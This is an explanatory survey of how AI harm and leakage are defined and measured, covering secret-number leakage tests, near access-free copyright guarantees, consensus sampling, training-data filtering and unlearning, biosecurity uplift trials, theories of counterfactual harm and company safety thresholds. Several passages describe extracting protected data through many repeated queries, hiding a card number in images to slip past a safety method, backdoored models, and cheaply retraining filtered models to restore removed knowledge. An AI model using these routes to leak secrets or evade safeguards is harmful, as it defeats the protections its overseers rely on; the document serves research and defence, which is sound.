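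A leakage test is easier to apply when the secret is short and well defined. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. All eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then trained programs to guess the number from the models' answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. In the best configurations, the programs recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6. For two of the other models, the programs never did better than chance on numbers with four or more digits.

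The researchers also tested whether a trained program could infer facts about a user, such as a health condition, from a model's routine answers. They compared the program with a judge that looked only for signs of the fact in the text. With both at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the program detected 14% of the facts and the judge detected 8.2%. Some of the information was in patterns that a reader would not notice, so a content rule could not have caught it.

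This setting lacked much of what makes a leakage limit hard to apply to dangerous knowledge. The forbidden answer was a particular number or fact, the researchers chose the prior, and a guess was either right or wrong. Fairoze and colleagues also assume that the model has instructions to protect that specific number and that the adversary knows its length.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) limits leakage without needing a list of secrets. It measures leakage relative to what safe models would have revealed anyway. The paper proves that an output can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits beyond that baseline, where R describes how closely the method keeps to the safe models. With R = 3, for example, an unsafe model could leak at most 2 extra bits through an answer.

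## Defining harm by comparison with a safer model

A provider that cannot list every secret can compare its model with a safer one. Differential privacy makes a similar comparison, between a release and one computed without a particular person's data. For a language model, the safer model is one that never saw the dangerous or protected material. If both models give the same answers with nearly the same probabilities, the material had little influence on what users receive.

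*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies this approach to copyright. To prove infringement under US law, a copyright owner has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who have never read each other's work can write identical poems without infringing, so a test of the output alone cannot determine whether someone infringed.

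For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the real model answers the prompt x with y. The real model is *k-near access-free* if, for every protected work, prompt and answer,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

The same limit holds for any set of answers, including all those that closely resemble C. Suppose a model that had never seen a page would reproduce it by chance once in 2^100 attempts. If k is 10, the real model reproduces it at most once in 2^90. If a user pastes the page into the prompt and asks for a copy, both models will reproduce it, and the definition allows this. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software.

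The formula looks like differential privacy with 2^k in place of e^ε, but it is a weaker requirement. It limits only the model's answers, so the parameters could contain a whole library as long as the answers do not reproduce it. It also allows small leaks, because a few bits are too little to copy a novel, although even one bit can reveal a diagnosis.

Training a separate model without each work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues need only two:

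1. Divide the training data into two halves, so that each protected work appears in only one of them.
2. Train one model on each half. For any work, at least one of the two models has never seen it.
3. Give each possible answer the lower of its two probabilities, then scale the results up so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the first model reproduces poem A half the time and otherwise generates one of two original verses, each with probability 25%. The second reproduces poem B half the time and otherwise generates the same two verses with the same probabilities. For each poem, the lower of the two models' probabilities is zero, because one model never reproduces it. For each verse, the lower probability is 25%, which becomes 50% after scaling. The combined model therefore reproduces neither poem, and k is 1 because each verse is twice as likely as under either model alone.

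For a given prompt, k is at most −log₂(1 − d), where d is the share of probability on which the two models disagree. This limit is 1 bit when they disagree on half of the probability and about 10 bits when they disagree on 99.9% of it.

### How a near access-free model can still copy

Aloni Cohen, who devised the downcoding attack on k-anonymity, found two ways in which a model can satisfy the guarantee and still copy. The first, in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025), relies on k differing between prompts. Suppose the training program also stores a table that links a summary of each work's ideas to its full text, and a user who has never read poem A asks for a poem with A's ideas. The first model outputs A with certainty. The second was not trained on A, but gives every possible text some tiny probability, say 2^−100 for A. The lower of the two probabilities is therefore 2^−100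 for A and zero for every other text, so scaling raises A to 100%. The theorem still holds because k is 100 bits for this prompt, but that limit is too loose to prevent copying.

Fixing k at a small value for all prompts does not help either, because the guarantee covers only one answer at a time. Suppose the safe model answers every question with a fair coin toss, and the real model's coin is slightly biased towards the correct value of one bit of a protected text. With k = 0.1, the coin can land on the correct value 53.6% of the time. Someone who asks about the same bit roughly 1,000 times can identify it with 99% confidence, then move on to the next bit. Cohen proves that a user can rebuild an entire training set this way, however small k is.

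These models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many ordinary settings. But near access-freeness permits verbatim copying, so showing that a model satisfies it does not by itself prove that the model will not copy.

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), by Niva Elkin-Koren, Uri Hacohen, Roi Livni and Shay Moran, argues that definitions of this kind fit copyright law poorly because they cover both too much and too little. The formulas limit every kind of influence a work might have, although copyright leaves ideas and facts free for anyone to use and permits some uses of protected passages. They also fail to protect a passage that appears in many other works, since a model trained without the original can still learn it from the copies.

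Cohen agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, but says nobody proposed this and calls the claim a straw man. The objection about copies is the serious one because, in Cohen's view, a mathematical condition can be useful if it is too strict, since it still prevents infringement, but not if it is too lenient.

Cohen's alternative takes its name from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a specification without seeing the original. It compares what a user would produce using the real model with what they would produce in a "clean room", using a model trained without the work or anything derived from it. If the user would copy the work with probability at most β in the clean room, the probability that they copy it using the real model must be at most κ. The guarantee covers everything the user does with the model, including asking many questions.

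Differential privacy provides this guarantee if each protected work has influenced at most one item in the training data. When δ is zero, the risk is at most

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β,

where N is the number of protected works that the data draw on. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, someone who accepts a 10% risk of copying in a wedding toast needs a β of about 3 in a billion. (Cohen's own figure of about one in a million seems to leave out the factor e^ε.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve between one in a million and one in a billion, but admits to having no good argument that people can avoid copying what they have read. Nobody can check a user's β, and Cohen considers it hopeless to remove every duplicate from the data for a large language model. The method suits collections of tens of thousands of items better.

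Dangerous knowledge is harder to handle than copyright because the harm lies in the idea rather than in one author's wording. If a developer split a large collection of web pages in two and trained a model on each half, both models would probably learn how the insecticide works, so taking the lower of their two probabilities would not remove that knowledge.

### Consensus sampling step by step

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, by Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir, extends the idea of Vyas and colleagues to harms other than copying. The provider has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It also chooses a limit R on the number of attempts. For each prompt, the procedure works as follows:

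1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to write exactly that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

An answer that only one model is likely to generate will rarely pass, even if it looks harmless. Suppose three models can give the answers a, b and u, where u is unsafe. The first model gives these answers with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the second with 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the third with 0.10, 0 and 0.90. The provider sets s = 2 and R = 3.

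| Result | Average of all three models | Average of the two lowest | Chance of acceptance | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 30% | 75% | 52% |
| b | 29% | 19.5% | 66% | 34% |
| u | 31% | 1% | 3% | 1.7% |
| No answer | | | | 12% |

If the provider picked a model at random each time, users would receive u in 31% of runs. Consensus sampling reduces this to about 1.7%, but each attempt fails with a probability of 49.5%, so all three attempts fail about 12% of the time.

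The guarantee covers any set U of unsafe answers. If r₁ to r_s are the s lowest probabilities with which individual models produce something in U, the procedure does so with a probability of at most

R · (r₁ + … + r_s) / s.

In the example, this is 3 × 1%, or 3%. The bound holds because the chance that a single attempt produces a given answer is the average of that answer's s lowest probabilities, which cannot exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Summing over the answers in U and over R attempts gives the bound.

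This argument doesn't depend on what makes an answer unsafe, so the guarantee also covers harms that nobody has thought of yet. This is a large advantage over a content rule or a list of forbidden answers, but the strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the safest s models are. Suppose b contains a hidden security flaw, while u is harmless. The two safest models now have risks of 0% and 39%, so the bound is 58.5%. The procedure gives b in 34% of runs, which is worse than the 29% from choosing a model at random, because two of the three models often give that answer.

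The same reasoning explains why each answer leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits. The procedure behaves exactly as if the safe models wrote R candidate answers by themselves and the unsafe models could only influence which candidate, if any, the user receives. There are only R + 1 such options, or four in the example.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir tested consensus sampling on images that can carry hidden messages. They used the image model Janus-Pro-7B for two ordinary sources and made a third source that hid a 20-digit card number in each image. The third source's images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It returned no image for 37% of the prompts with R = 1, and it returned an image for every prompt with R = 4.

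The test was easy in two ways, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The third source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it simple to catch, and the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. Even so, the paper's formula predicts that the method will give no answer about 6% of the time with R = 4, so the observed rate of zero was partly luck.

### When the models disagree or are all unsafe

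Separately trained language models may agree much less. The procedure compares exact texts, and two models can give the same advice in different words. They may be so unlikely to write the same long answer that the user almost never gets one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* calls this a crucial limitation and suggests that the method is better suited to tightly constrained answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula.

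More attempts make an answer more likely but loosen the guarantee. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the probability of no answer after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. Bringing this bound below 5% takes 29 attempts, and the risk may then be 29 times that of the safe models. This is acceptable if the safe models almost never produce harmful output, but not if they do so once in a hundred answers.

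*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes a procedure that never returns an empty answer. After R rejections, it chooses one of the rejected candidates. This adds a term to the risk, equal to the probability of reaching this stage multiplied by the probability that the chosen candidate is unsafe. The paper reports better safety than ordinary consensus sampling in its experiments, and argues that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows. But making it negligible takes many attempts if the models rarely agree. In the example with a, b and u, most rejected candidates are u, and the final selection favours answers to which one model gives a high probability, so the paper's rule would raise the overall share of unsafe answers from 1.7% to about 10%.

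Leakage also adds up over repeated calls. The hidden card number in the image test contains about 67 bits. Setting R = 3 allows 2 bits per answer, so 34 answers could be enough to convey it. As with near access-freeness, the provider has a guarantee for each answer but not for a long series.

Finally, some of the models have to be safe. This is a reasonable hope if the danger is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. It is less reasonable when users try to evade safeguards, because one technique often works on many models. With dangerous knowledge, the models may all have learned the same recipe from the same web pages and would then agree on it.

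### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to create a model that lacks the recipe by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the two-stage version, a classifier then selected which of those to remove. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

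The researchers tested the models on expert-written questions about dual-use biology, which served as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model did not see the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

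In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach at Anthropic, filtering material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which they report as a 33% reduction. Because the unfiltered model scored only slightly above guessing, the result is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a more capable model.

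The researchers also found it hard to judge a filter in advance. A classifier based on a larger model sorted artificial test documents best, but the trained model's harmful knowledge rose slightly when they added this classifier as a second stage to the filter they eventually chose. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

Outsiders have little evidence about how companies filter training data for commercial models. OpenAI said it had removed hazardous biological material from the training data of a downloadable model it released in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies reveal very little about this stage of training.

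A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents can miss short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short French passages in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology.

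After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model would have with 1/7,000 of the training computation. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction was 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It still learned to refuse medical questions when trained to do so, and learned this better than an unfiltered model did, so a model apparently does not need to know a subject well to recognise questions about it.

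### Removing knowledge after training

*Unlearning* alters a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, and it takes much less computation than training a new model. But it often suppresses the knowledge without erasing it, and a little further training can bring it back. An unlearned model is therefore a poor substitute for one that was never trained on the material. If a provider used an unlearned model as the baseline, the provider's actual model could pass the comparison because both models still contained the same knowledge.

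Filtering lasts longer than safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted further training on the removed subject more than ten times as well as models with such safeguards, and Rathi and Radford report a similar advantage over unlearning. This matters mostly for downloadable models, which anyone can retrain, but even there the resistance is limited. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models trained on proteins instead of text. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $100 of computing, even in the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that for dangerous knowledge the obstacle may be obtaining the data, since the harmless test material they used had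 cost over $200,000 to create.

Filtering also withholds the knowledge from everyone, including farmers who have a legitimate use for it. A provider could train one model for the public and others for vetted specialists, but each would need its own training run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reduces this cost by giving one model several removable modules. For example, the virology module always learns from virology data, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Switching the module off later removes most of what the model learned about virology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) likewise confines what a model learns about biology from Wikipedia to parameters the developer can delete.

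In Roland and colleagues' tests, one model with four modules nearly matched five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training. It also worked much better than filtering when only some of the training data was correctly labelled. But removing a module could still leave considerable knowledge behind. In an experiment with children's stories, a model without the module for stories about deadlines handled them as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. A filtered model did as well as an ordinary one at 65%, presumably because stories on different subjects have much in common. In tests with virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, the separation was greater in larger models.

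Such a model gives a provider two nearly identical versions, one with the dangerous subject and one without. Comparing them is close to the comparison that near access-freeness requires, but for a whole subject instead of a single work.

### What a filtered model can still infer

A training filter is also a content rule. It checks documents or tokens one at a time, so the harmless pieces it leaves in can combine to reveal what it removed, just as harmless tables combined to expose Alice. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that gives the treaty's year, which opens the safe. Other documents may still mention that diplomats signed the treaty two years after a war and in the same spring as a famous flood. A model also trained on text about the war and the flood could work out the year.

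*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, showed that models can make this kind of inference. The researchers trained models on five tasks whose data only implied a fact. The models could then state the fact and use it in new tasks without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines models' related ability to use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later.

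These experiments used small puzzles, so they do not show whether a model could reconstruct a long technical procedure in this way. Treutlein and colleagues called for more realistic tests that bear on safety. Rathi and Radford's model did not reconstruct enough medical knowledge to pass an exam, but it was far smaller than today's leading models.

The protein results show that a model can also recover some skill from related material. When Maiwald and colleagues enlarged their models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' correlation score for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins rose by 0.196. The score for models trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071, about 36% as much. Filtering reduced performance mostly on one family of viruses, and hardly at all on some others.

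These figures also show what researchers mean when they say filtering becomes more effective with scale. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens because unfiltered models improve faster, though filtered models may improve too. A promise to stay close to a model that never saw the dangerous material therefore offers less protection as that model gets better at working things out. A provider would have to measure what the comparison model can do, as well as how far its own model is from it.

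For some kinds of harm, leaving material out of the training data may not produce a safe model. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and are sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

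### Missing facts in the prompt

A user can also supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and asked each question with and without its summary. Their filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding training after filtering to disrupt the models' handling of the subject largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both trained further and given the summaries.

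The same weakness can be useful in a service that the provider controls. The provider could keep sensitive facts in a separate database and let the model query it only for trusted users. The farmer's doctor would then get a full answer about the insecticide, while an anonymous user would get only what the filtered model can produce without the database.

Comparison with a filtered model misses most of the help a model gives by explaining text in its prompt. If both models receive the same paper, both can explain it, so the answer is harmless under near access-freeness, just as it is when a user pastes in a poem. This is reasonable for a poem, because the user already has the text, but someone who pastes in a technical paper may not understand it, and the explanation could be the help they need. O'Brien and colleagues expect the added danger to be limited where a search tool supplies the facts,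 because a person could use the same tool directly. That depends on how much the person could have done with the search results alone.

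## Defining harm by what people can do with the model and without it

To find out what people could have done without a model, researchers can give the model to some people and only a search engine to others, then compare how well they do the same task. They call the difference *uplift*. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the word usually means a change in human ability from access to AI, whether welcome or dangerous. Because uplift measures what people manage to do, rather than what an adversary comes to believe as in a definition based on leaked information, it includes help with calculations and with finding mistakes.

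If p₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it, uplift is either the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁/p₀. As with privacy risks, a ratio can make a very small rise look large.

Uplift also needs a baseline. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define "material uplift" as the increase beyond what someone could achieve with other public tools, such as an ordinary internet search. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

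### How an uplift trial works

The largest trial in a physical laboratory so far is the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe. It had four main steps:

1. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.
2. An independent statistician assigned each person at random to one of two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.
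3. Both groups spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks that stand in for producing a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.
4. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the people who scored them did not know who had used a model.

People who choose to use a chatbot may also be more diligent or better informed. Random assignment ensures that such differences between the groups arise only by chance. Examiners who expect the model to help may mark its users more generously, which blind scoring prevents. Participants will still know whether they have a chatbot, and that may affect how hard they try.

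### What the trials found

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Even that difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could fairly easily have produced it.

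After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. But the models often gave wrong answers when they had to analyse DNA sequences, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

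Tests on a computer have produced very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

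The comparison with experts is not quite fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time. The assignment was also not fully random, since ten novices alternated between conditions in a fixed order. On the other hand, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so people better at using the models might have gained more.

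The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues scored written answers, while Hong and colleagues scored cells and DNA. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, distinguishes "real uplift" in laboratory results from uplift in knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing estimates from such different studies and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

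Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a larger study in which 527 non-experts each wrote a plan for a fictional attack with one of the four kinds of weapon. One group used a search engine and another used an unreleased model. A third group wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts then rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the rating scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon changed the model's training and its filters before release, and in a second test the model stayed below the thresholds.

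The study also shows how far the results of a test of the text can differ from those of a test of uplift. The experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 69% of the chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. The model therefore exceeded the test's 10% threshold for all four kinds of weapon, but the researchers confirmed material uplift for only one.

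The study may have missed uplift in the other three, since each group had only about 45 people per kind of weapon and the standard was strict. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra day. Because nobody carried out the plans, the experts could only estimate whether they would have worked.

### What a small trial cannot rule out

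Suppose a trial has 50 people in each group, and 10% succeed without the model and 13% with it. The usual 95% interval for the difference is 3 percentage points plus or minus

1.96 · √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n ),

where n is the number of people in each group. This comes to about 12.5 points, so the interval runs from −9.5 to 15.5 points. A company could truthfully report that it found "no significant uplift". But the same data are compatible with a model that raises the success rate from 10% to more than 25%.

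| People in each group | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | −9.5 to 15.5 points |
| 200 | −3.2 to 9.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 to 5.8 points |

A trial would need nearly 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 13%. That is feasible for an online quiz but hardly for an eight-week laboratory study. Yet a rise of 3 percentage points could matter a great deal, since it would mean three more successes for every hundred people who tried.

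Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the main measure, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

A developer that wants to show its model is safe should instead state, before the trial begins, the largest uplift it would accept. It can claim success only if the whole interval lies below that limit. In the example with 50 people per group, it could not claim success for any limit under 15.5 points.

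A recent release shows what happens without such a rule. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used its rival Kimi K3, two models that anyone can download. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6, a gap due mostly to one Kimi K3 user who scored 56. Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistical significance, but still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

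That conclusion does not follow from the trial, because no group worked without a model. Ten people are also too few to establish how often a model's users make any progress. If one of ten participants scores above zero, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%. Where one successful person could cause a catastrophe, the participant who scored 56 matters more than the typical participant, who scored zero.

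Trials of novices also reveal little about other users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that states may gain relatively less because they can already do so much, but that even a small gain could have larger consequences when combined with a state's specialists and advanced equipment. Results also become outdated quickly. Two newer models came out before the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025.

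### Two accounts of harm in a single case

A trial estimates an average over many people. To decide whether one company's answer harmed anyone, a court or regulator needs a definition that works for a single case.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under some default action. If U measures how well off the person is, the harm is

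max( 0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome) ),

averaged over the possible outcomes if it is uncertain what would have happened. For a chatbot, the default could be a refusal. If a poisoner would have failed without the answer, the answer did the full harm to his victim. If he would have succeeded anyway, it did none.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) ask instead whether the action caused an outcome worse than a default level of well-being and worse than an alternative. Their technical notion of causation lets one imagine a different action while keeping selected other facts as they actually were, which matters when something else would have produced the same result.

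Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a soldier drowning in a river. An officer does not rescue him, and an enemy shoots him. Had the officer pulled him out, a second enemy would have shot him instead. On the counterfactual account, the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. On the causal account, one may hold fixed that the second enemy did not shoot. The soldier would then have survived if rescued, so the officer harmed him. Richens and colleagues consider this verdict too harsh, since the officer only failed to help.

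### Ten companies with the same answer

Suppose that ten companies offer chatbots that would all give the same dangerous answer. Of the people who attempt a certain attack, 10% succeed if no chatbot answers and 40% succeed if at least one does. If only one company's chatbot stops giving the answer, attackers use another and the success rate stays at 40%. Each company can therefore say that it adds nothing. If all ten stop, the rate falls to 10%, so together they add 30 percentage points.

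Applied to one company at a time, the counterfactual account supports each company's claim that it adds no harm. To measure the full harm, we have to treat the ten as a single agent and compare a world in which they all answer with one in which none does. But the account does not specify how to divide the 30 points among them. If the companies had entered the market one after another, the first would have added all 30 points and the other nine none. Averaging over every possible order of entry gives each company 3 points.

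Under the causal account, which company caused the harm depends on which companies the attacker asks. If he asks only company A, we can hold fixed that he received nothing from the other nine. Without A's answer, he would then have lacked the information, so A caused the harm and the other nine did not. This verdict is sensible after an attack, but before release nobody knows which company an attacker will choose.

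If he collects the same answer from all ten, no company is a cause by itself, because he still has nine answers after any one is removed. Under the later version of Halpern's definition of causation, which Beckers and colleagues cite, only the ten answers together are the cause, and each is part of it. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) also cites Chockler and Halpern's earlier measure of responsibility for such cases. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this one made a difference. Here nine other companies would have to withdraw first, so each company's responsibility is one tenth.

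The officer example is a weaker objection here, because a company that supplies an answer does more than fail to help. Richens and colleagues also allow a narrower calculation that ignores some of an action's side effects, such as the attacker's switch to another company. It would lead to the same conclusion about A as the causal account, though they think it measures the wrong thing in the officer's case.

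Courts have faced a similar problem. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold all five operators liable.

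They also doubt that a company in this position adds no harm. An attacker may not know that a rival's model can help, or may find that model harder to use. Two models with different strengths may help more together than either does alone. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so the argument about switching does not apply to them.

Comparing a model with its rivals can also hide a gradual increase in risk, which Williams and colleagues liken to a frog not noticing that the water is heating up. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises attackers' success rate by 3 percentage points over the best existing model. The rate climbs from 10% to 40%, but each company can call its own contribution small. A trial with 50 people per group would probably not detect any of these increases.

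### Thresholds in company policies

Many companies have already adopted definitions of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI models, lists capability thresholds as a shared feature. These are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks and need new protections. Most of the thresholds leave open how much help is too much, and they differ in what the model is compared with.

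Meta's February 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, sets its critical threshold at a catastrophe that "would not occur without this particular model". None of the ten companies would reach that threshold. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, and these tools may or may not include other companies' models. Reflection AI compares Beam with other downloadable models and rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because similar abilities are already widely available. On one test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, all 13 models it compared scored above the human expert reference level, and Beam scored highest. The developer of any of these models could point to rival models to argue that its own adds little.

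Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons. It reaches the second if it lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise require one of the world's few leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Under that baseline, a model's help would still count if a rival's newer model offered the same help, and small increases from one model to the next would add up.

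Anthropic measures danger against this baseline, but its promises about how it will respond are less firm than before. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

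OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues also quote, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Williams and colleagues found provisions that refer to competitors in six of the thirteen company frameworks published by October 2025. They point out that a company rarely has enough information to judge how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival protects it.

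### California's exception for public information

California has put a baseline into law. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to assess thresholds for such risks and to report certain incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, these risks include a model that gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

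The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does not count information from a model towards catastrophic risk if the public can already find it in "a substantially similar form" elsewhere, such as in an encyclopedia. The other source cannot be a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots. This condition settles the case of the ten companies, because a rival's chatbot does not qualify as another source.

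| Rule | What it compares the model with | Result if nine rivals offer the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework of February 2025 | A world without this one model | Below the threshold |
| Reflection AI's framework | Comparable downloadable models | Below the threshold if the rivals' models are downloadable |
| Amazon's framework | Public research and existing tools | Depends on whether a rival's model counts as a tool |
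| Anthropic's threshold for new weapons | For example, the best models of 2023 | Can still be above the threshold |
| SB 53 | Public sources other than foundation models | The exception does not apply |

The scope of the exception is unclear. If somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so the next chatbot to give that answer might be exempt. An answer that combines facts from twenty public papers might not be "substantially similar" to any of them, so the exception may not cover it. The exception also depends only on whether similar information is available elsewhere, so it doesn't account for the extra help that a novice gets when a chatbot explains a published recipe.

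### Whether safety is a property of the model

All these rules are meant to establish whether a model is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, this can't be determined without specifying how and where people will use the model. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. A model could avoid ever writing such an email only by refusing to write any emails.

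Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email filters, for instance, work whether a person or a program wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account together, which reveals more than judging each request separately. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

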